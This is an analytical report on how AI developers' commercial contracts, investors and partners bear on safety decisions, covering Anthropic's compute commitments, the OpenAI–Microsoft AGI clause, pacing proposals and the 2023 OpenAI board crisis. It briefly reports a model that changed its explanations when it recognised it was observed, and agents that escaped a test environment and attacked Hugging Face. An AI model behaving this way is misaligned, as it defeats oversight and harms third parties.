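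The rule also applies to the critics, many of whom have interests of their own. Sacks, Baker and Palihapitiya are technology investors. Jensen Huang was chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that use open models, when he organised the letter in favour of those models and said that there had been excessive alarm about AI. The Platformer writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, as the writer discloses. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, but disclosing them helps readers see where to check more carefully. Readers can sometimes do so, for example by reading a proposed law to see whom it exempts.

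A statement that damages the speaker's own interests normally deserves extra trust. With AI it can be hard to tell which statements those are, because a company that calls its model dangerous may also be promoting it as powerful. Some admissions are much harder to read as promotion. OpenAI, for example, reported that its GPT-6 Astra model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model sometimes recognised it was being observed and changed its explanations to suit the test. A business deciding whether to let an AI agent run its software learns from this that OpenAI has more trouble checking what the agent is doing, which seems unlikely to help sell it.

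## The case that commercial success and safety support each other

Amodei has argued for years that commercial success and safety can support each other, because customers pay for models they can control and a successful company can set standards that its rivals copy. Critics of the developers mostly assume that the two conflict.

### What business customers pay for

In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable or making things up. By December 2025 he was arguing more generally that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs the same qualities in AI to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

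This argument is reasonable but limited. A bank that lets an AI agent move money needs to know that the agent will follow instructions, and a technique that makes the agent more obedient may also make it less likely to pursue goals of its own. Customers can also leave a bad supplier quickly. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the newspaper that investors' more immediate question about "model misbehavior" was whether it would stop the company growing.

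But customers mostly pay to avoid problems they can see, such as errors, needless refusals and agents that ignore instructions. These happen often enough for a customer to compare suppliers and switch. Customers can't compare suppliers on a catastrophe that has never happened, and most of its victims would not be the developer's customers. Preventing visible problems can even conflict with preventing catastrophes. A model that does exactly what its user asks is a better product, but it is more dangerous if the user wants to build a weapon.

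Invented figures illustrate how much more a safeguard could be worth to the world than to a developer's customers. Suppose it costs the developer $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would then be worth $500 million a year to the world, but only $10 million a year to the customers if they would suffer 2% of the damage. Each customer would also get the protection whether or not it helped to pay.

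Shareholders have more to lose, since a disaster could destroy a company worth $2 trillion. On these figures, they would gain by paying for the safeguard themselves. But executives would have to act on a tiny probability that nobody can measure, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however many people the disaster harms.

Amodei has also described safety work as a commercial burden. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and makes it "even harder" for itself "because we have all this safety stuff", Fortune reported. This suggests that customers don't pay for all of that work.

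### What Amazon promises its partners

Amazon and Google can't simply outvote Anthropic's directors on safety, because their shares carry no general voting rights. Developers have also become less dependent on any one investor. Digital Today reported that some of OpenAI's investors joined a recent Anthropic funding round. Microsoft's cloud already offered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before Amazon invested in OpenAI. A developer with several powerful partners can more easily refuse an unreasonable demand from one of them.

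Garman's promise that Amazon will treat its partners fairly rests partly on AWS's habit of working with them. According to TechDaily's *AWS Pledges $50 Billion to OpenAI, Further Investing in AI Ecosystem*, he said AWS knew from its early days that it couldn't build every service itself and had "built this muscle up". AWS also has good reason to keep the promise, because other companies would stop selling through its cloud if it cheated them.

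Fair dealing between partners doesn't protect the public, though, since Amazon could treat both developers fairly and still want both to release new models as soon as possible. Amazon can also influence the developers without having votes. Garman expects cloud providers to make more use of model routing, in which software automatically sends each task to a suitable model. Whoever runs the router will have a lot of influence over which developer gets the revenue.

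Commercial partners sometimes support slower AI development in public. After Amodei called for it in September 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to the Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. But Microsoft gave up nothing by supporting the idea at the time, so his statement is weak evidence of what the company would do if OpenAI delayed a model that Microsoft was waiting to sell.

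### The race to the top

Even if customers won't pay for protection against catastrophe, Amodei thinks one company can push its rivals to provide it. He calls this the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives his fullest account of how it works. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them. Its responsible practices attract talented staff, so competitors have to match those practices to recruit. Its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

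When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards for more capable models, and other leading developers followed with their own versions. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made the same promise that day.

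Amodei also thinks that researchers need powerful models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Trying to learn about dangerous AI from them, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models offer a great deal of insight into what goes wrong. This is a good argument for giving researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for Anthropic having to build them, since outside researchers could learn much of the same from a rival's models if the rival gave them access.

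Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence on its rivals' practices, its lead also speeds up the whole field. He says that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic can influence rivals from second place, it has less reason to be first. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate", and that the benefit of rivals copying them doesn't outweigh the harm of rivals trying to catch up with its models. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous the technology is. Someone who expects good engineering to control it, as Amodei does, will value the better practices more than someone who doesn't.

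### Amodei's plan to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei concluded that good practices at individual companies were no longer enough, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and could outrun people's ability to control it. OpenAI had also seriously lost control of its agents. In July about 1,200 of them escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

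He proposed what he called pacing, meaning that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting development. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. This depends on rivals, and some of it also needs government help.
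- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The possibilities ran from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

US antitrust law could prevent American AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. It can treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, and a court that classified a slowdown that way probably wouldn't accept safety as a defence. Holland & Knight thought companies would be in a much better position if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. Amodei suggested government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Altman replied that companies could start reassuring the public without one. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as pausing its own training, but it doesn't settle whether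 rivals may agree on a common limit.

Agreement with China would be harder still, partly because a limit on self-improvement would be difficult to verify. Amodei compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but The New Indian Express pointed out that satellites can count missiles. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions.

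The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies did sign an accord on superintelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

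### OpenAI's proposal and its delayed listing

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits, revised over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before any company passes a limit. OpenAI had suggested a similar measure, a cap on the yearly growth of AI capability, as early as 2023.

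The new part was a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code. Pachocki conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't include the gains models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). He didn't say where the first limit should be, and the proposal left open who would enforce it.

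The first step in Amodei's plan is one Anthropic can take alone, while OpenAI's limits become binding only when other companies accept them. OpenAI's reason is that a cautious company shouldn't fall behind a careless one. It said it had paused some training in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were working to similar standards.

Altman had also given safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's stock market listing. He told Fortune in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of what safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said that the industry couldn't let "incentives for profit" get in the way (The Indian Express, 2026, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026*).

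OpenAI may have put off its IPO partly for safety, but it also had other reasons. In June the New York Times reported that the company was considering waiting until 2027, at a time when SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. She added that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

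### Which statements are expensive to fake

Economists use the theory of costly signals to judge statements like these. A promise is informative if it costs an insincere company so much more than a sincere one that only the sincere one will make it.

Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to a developer. A careful developer loses only $500 million by delaying a model, because it uses the time for safety work it wanted to do anyway, while a careless one has no use for the time and loses $2 billion. Only the careful developer will delay, so outsiders can infer from a delay that the developer is careful. If delaying cost each of them $100 million, both would do it and outsiders would learn nothing.

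By this test, proposals that bind nobody until everyone signs are weak evidence of sincerity, because a careless company could support them without giving anything up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* extends the accusation of regulatory capture to pacing, and if it is right, such a company might profit from these proposals. Altman's delayed listing is also weak evidence, because his company was already leaning towards 2027 and didn't need the money yet.

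Anthropic devoted 80 of the 261 pages of its prospectus to risk. Although these disclosures could put off investors, they are weak evidence that the company is careful, because the threat of lawsuits would have led a careless company to write much the same.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months, with "real commercial consequences". ChatGPT reached the public first. The account is his own, and Anthropic was then much smaller and had fewer investors to please, but it describes an action rather than a promise.

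On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no safety incident had prompted it, which would make it better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pause in September, since a company that has just lost control of its models may have to stop whether it is careful or not.

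The same announcement included a much less demanding measure. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* described this as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with rivals.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the delay caused the rise, investors were rewarding caution, and even an insincere company would have had a reason to announce a delay. The investor Michael Burry had already suggested that the industry's calls for a slowdown were a cynical way to raise the value of AI products before share sales, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI*. But one day's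 price change is poor evidence of why investors bought, and US stocks had fallen on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay.

Embedded evaluators fit the theory best, because letting outsiders inspect a company is far more damaging if it has something to hide. But a promise to host them is only as informative as the access they get, and Mowshowitz wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet given evaluators access to everything an employee would see.

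A harder test is whether a company keeps an old commitment when it comes due. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level before it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but Obsolete found that the company hadn't published the detailed warning-sign tests that were part of the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did set thresholds for ASL-4. Companies do need to revise old policies, but outsiders learn less from a promise if the company can rewrite it before having to keep it.

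Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its current delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Extending the delay while OpenAI pressed ahead would cost Anthropic much more than announcing it did, and would be much better evidence that Amodei meant what he said.

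## Contracts that attach money to safety questions

The cost of delaying a model's release depends partly on what the developer has already agreed to pay. Anthropic's largest bills come from compute commitments, which are contracts to buy a set amount of computing power over several years. Anthropic owes these payments even if it decides its next model isn't safe enough to release, so they make that decision more expensive.

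Until April 2026, the financial obligations between OpenAI and Microsoft under their agreement depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most work at least as well as people can.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic described its main supply contracts in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026 and amended twice in November. Most details in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The higher Google and Microsoft sums come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, which compared the October version with the 10 November version.

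| Supplier | Sum | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, once first periods end in January and March 2027 |
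| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | As with Google and Amazon, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it, because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site |

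Anthropic's contract with Amazon sets a minimum of $110 billion in purchases of services by April 2036. If Anthropic had bought only $90 billion by then, it would owe Amazon the other $20 billion under what Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* calls a "true-up" provision.

The SpaceX contracts are much looser. Anthropic would pay at most $120.5 billion, and it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the contracts could end as early as late April and late June 2027 if either side gave notice as soon as allowed.

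Either company can end the contract at short notice. This makes it cheaper for Anthropic to slow down, but it also lets a competitor withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power, because SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, a rival to Claude. When an unconfirmed rumour suggested that the arrangement would end in mid-2027, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

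### Why the reported totals differ

Press estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from $417 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they include different items and date from different times.

The lowest figure, $417 billion, leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic has reserved for later years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), a summary of Fortune's reporting. The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion covered only cloud computing agreements in a draft of the prospectus. Reuters counted at least $518 billion in a September draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, across six contracts: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI arm, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion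 for the chip designer AMD. Reuters reported that Anthropic either couldn't cancel about 80% of the total or would have to pay it regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up almost exactly that share.

By late October the SpaceX, Google and Microsoft contracts had grown. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reported a New York Times tally of $807 billion for the contracts in the public filing, including up to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

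Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Both figures run to 2045 and exclude the later Google chips, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Without those chips, the contracts in the New York Times tally come to about $657 billion, so Anthropic's total must include well over $200 billion of deals that the October filing didn't list individually.

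Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion is the most complete, but about $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. That leaves roughly $680 billion that Anthropic can't easily get out of.

### What a 12-month delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model at the end of 2026, finds something alarming in its tests, and holds the model back for all of 2027. The Amazon contract costs $11 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, and the SpaceX contracts cost $37.2 billion a year at the full monthly rate, for a total of about $48 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale.

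Anthropic could cancel the SpaceX part by giving notice. If it did so as early as possible, it would avoid at least the second half of the year's payments, about $18.6 billion, though it would also lose the capacity. But the example leaves out every other supplier. Anthropic's commitments for the year to 30 September 2027 come to $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest contracts alone would average $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything.

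The delay costs Anthropic whatever extra profit the new model would have brought in. The sums owed to Amazon are not part of that cost, because Anthropic would owe the same amount if it released the model on time. Compute commitments matter because they determine how much revenue Anthropic needs while it waits. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimated that annual revenue would have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

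Anthropic's existing models would also keep earning money. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it said customers consistently wanted more computing power than it had. It bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of the year, while training, research and internal use took most of the rest. If Anthropic also slowed its work on later models, it could use some of that computing power to serve more customers.

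It could also use them for safety research. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

AI models lose customers quickly as they age. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive.

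The 80% figure overstates the cost of a delay, since many of those customers had upgraded from an older Claude model and might have stayed with it if nothing newer had come out. They might instead have switched to OpenAI or Google, so the cost depends heavily on what rivals release in the meantime. Anthropic acknowledged this risk when it warned investors that its safety measures might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, Yeni Şafak reported.

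In November 2026, six state financial officers asked for this kind of calculation. They wanted sensitivity analyses showing how delays of 6, 12 and 24 months would change a company's finances. State financial officers, such as treasurers, look after public money, so they have reason to ask what caution would cost shareholders.

Public figures are enough for a crude version. The table below assumes that Anthropic keeps every contract and that its costs other than computing stay at their third-quarter level, about $31 billion a year. For contract payments in the second year, it uses $116 billion, the average amount due per year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. The shortfall is what Anthropic would have to take from its savings.

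| Length of delay | Contract payments due | Shortfall if revenue stays at its third-quarter level | Shortfall if revenue falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $35 billion | $17 billion | $34 billion |
| 12 months | $71 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion |
| 24 months | $187 billion | $112 billion | $180 billion |

Anthropic expected the share sale to bring in $84.6 billion, which would take its savings to about $217 billion. On these assumptions, it could survive a 12-month delay even if it lost half its revenue. A 24-month delay with the same loss of revenue would use up most of its money, and it would still have to pay more than $100 billion a year.

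The estimates are rough, and partner fees would fall along with sales. Still, they suggest that for the next year or so the commercial pressure on Anthropic comes less from the threat of bankruptcy than from the fear of losing customers, growing more slowly and seeing its share price fall. Those losses are easier to accept for the sake of safety than bankruptcy would be, though executives and investors may not feel that way when they face the choice.

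Anthropic has also shown that its contracts don't rule out delay. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

### Funding that depends on growth

Some of the money promised to Anthropic is conditional. Amazon's remaining instalments depend on milestones for computing capacity. Google's depend on performance targets, according to The Deep Feed (2026), a newsletter citing TechCrunch. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), summarising a Fortune article, reports that Google and AMD link part of their funding to lease obligations or to getting their equipment running.

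Amazon's condition is a milestone for computing capacity, so Anthropic could hold back one finished model without necessarily losing an instalment, but it would probably lose one if it slowed its whole expansion. The condition therefore conflicts more with Amodei's wider proposal to pace AI development than with the decision to hold back a particular model.

Anthropic may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes to cover payments on its equipment leases. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses conditions on its revenue, which would cost about $1.7 billion more a year on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would give it about $49 billion of shares for $42 billion of debt.

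Anthropic would pay the same penalty for missing the revenue condition whether it had held back an unsafe model or customers had stopped buying. The penalty is small compared with Anthropic's savings, and it matters only if a delay pushes revenue below the agreed level. But this is the clearest reported example of a contract that charges Anthropic for lost sales regardless of the cause.

Broadcom has taken on some of the risk too. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment, and Broadcom will make up the difference if the sale raises less than 72.5% of the amount still owed. If Anthropic owed $50 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, for example, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion. Its total exposure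 could reach about $43 billion, so it has a strong interest in Anthropic's sales even though it sells no AI model of its own.

### What declaring AGI would have ended

OpenAI started as a non-profit, and its 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, it received a licence only to technology that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The clause was meant to stop an investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI thought could transform the world.

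OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also attached money to a technical judgement that experts don't agree how to make, which is whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had privately adopted a financial test the year before, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

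A profit test is easier to check than a test of intelligence, but profit doesn't show how capable a model is. A model that could break into power stations would fail the test if it sold badly. OpenAI was also losing money, so the test made an early declaration of AGI very unlikely and mostly protected Microsoft.

The two companies revised the clause in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. A verified declaration would have had three main effects:

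- Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud would no longer have been the only one through which other businesses could build on OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI would have stopped sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were otherwise due to last until 2030.

Under the revision, Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Before it, a declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's access to the most advanced models.

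OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from denying it. The 20% revenue share cost OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales. For each $2 billion it lost, Microsoft would have recovered perhaps $540 million through the higher value of its 27% stake, leaving it about $1.5 billion worse off.

The clause could have slanted safety claims in an unusual way, by rewarding OpenAI for announcing AGI and Microsoft for playing down the same system. Announcing AGI is close to issuing a warning, because it tells the public that AI can now do most of what people do. OpenAI also had reasons not to announce it, since doing so might have alarmed customers and brought stricter regulation. It never declared AGI while the clause was in force, so its conduct doesn't show how strong the temptation was.

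### Why the companies chose a panel and then dropped it

An independent panel is an obvious remedy when both parties to a contract have a financial interest in how a question is answered. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could expect the other to accept its judgement, and a court would have struggled to define AGI. Experts with no stake in either company could at least have answered without regard to who would profit.

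The panel, however, would only have checked declarations that OpenAI chose to make. It could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI prematurely to escape its payments, but it couldn't have acted if OpenAI built a dangerously capable system and said nothing. It was designed to protect Microsoft's money, and any benefit to the public would have been a side effect. OpenAI also didn't specify in its announcement who would choose the experts or which definition of AGI they would use, and a company that lost billions of dollars because of their decision would have had strong reason to dispute both.

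The companies removed the clause six months later, before the panel had anything to decide. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this might break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally. The companies said the new terms would bring more clarity, flexibility and predictability.

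Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI's payments now depend only on its sales, an end date and a cap, so neither company gains under the contract by exaggerating or understating a model's capabilities. This is a more thorough solution than the panel, which would have left both companies' incentives unchanged and relied on others to resist them.

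But the companies also removed the clause's safeguard, so OpenAI's board can no longer keep its most powerful models from Microsoft by declaring them AGI. Whether this matters depends on how much one trusted the board to use that power against its largest investor when the technology was most valuable.

Developers would face the same choice between a judge and a fixed rule if they tried to make compute commitments safer. According to Tom's Hardware's list, Anthropic can leave most of its contracts only when a supplier fails to deliver or breaks the terms. Anthropic could ask Amazon for a clause suspending its minimum payments while it delays a model for safety reasons. But a developer with weak sales would then be tempted to call an ordinary delay a safety delay, and Amazon would be tempted to deny that any delay was for safety. The two would need somebody neutral to decide, as OpenAI and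 Microsoft did.

A right to postpone a fixed amount of payment for any reason would avoid that problem. Amazon would probably charge more for this right, because it would be left with idle capacity. But the price would be known in advance, and nobody would have to prove that a model was dangerous before using the right.

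## Cases where a partner's interests met a safety decision

Cloud providers have reasons to influence developers' safety decisions, and their partnerships give them ways to try. Five episodes between 2022 and 2026 offer some evidence of whether they have done so. There is much more evidence about Microsoft and OpenAI than about Amazon, Google and Anthropic, mainly because a trial in spring 2026 made many of Microsoft's and OpenAI's private messages public. The trial came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, filed against both companies in 2024.

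### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 a non-profit board governed OpenAI, whose stated mission was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November the directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

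Safety was part of the directors' reason for firing Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written a report on Altman at the request of other directors. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered the trial. Two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The directors doubted that Altman was telling them what they needed to know to oversee the company, but they weren't trying to block a particular dangerous model.

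Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, called Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the shares they had not yet received would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

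Hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft, and five days after the dismissal the board voted to bring Altman back. Sutskever voted for his return. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

Microsoft's offer gave the staff a lot of bargaining power. Employees who resign in protest usually give up their unvested shares, but Microsoft was prepared to replace those shares. The directors still had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the company might soon have had few employees left. But Microsoft didn't start the revolt. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to say they would resign. Many might have left even without an offer from Microsoft.

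Nadella's reasons were largely commercial. He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. He also said he never got a clear explanation from the directors, and he suspected that "jealousy" or miscommunication led to Altman's dismissal, California Insider reported. If his account is accurate, Microsoft didn't knowingly overrule a safety judgement. Because the directors had kept their reasons so private, their largest investor could treat the crisis as a management failure.

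Microsoft also advised Altman on who should replace the directors. In messages on 21 November, Nadella and Scott rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a safety background, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

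Microsoft's influence over the new board had limits. It put forward 13 or 14 candidates, and OpenAI initially chose none of them, according to The American Bazaar. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's views. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later became a director.

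The trial documents also describe commercial pressure before the crisis. In 2022 Murati noted that the goal cited most often inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach this target to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation. An investor that ties its next payment to sales can affect what a company works on without mentioning safety. However, Murati's notes don't show that OpenAI shortened any safety test to reach the target.

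Much of this evidence is strong because it comes from messages people wrote at the time and testimony they gave under oath. But the documents are a partial record that Musk's side selected, as GeekWire pointed out, and Musk was seeking up to $134 billion in damages. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers also used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The documents are therefore better evidence of what Microsoft did in those five days than of how the partnership usually worked.

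### Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft was preparing to use OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, in its search engine, Bing. The two companies had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft said that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021. Any model that reached an agreed capability threshold would need a review before its first release.

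Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's approval, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that the New Yorker published in April 2026. The users didn't know they were talking to the new model. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* said that the investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents.

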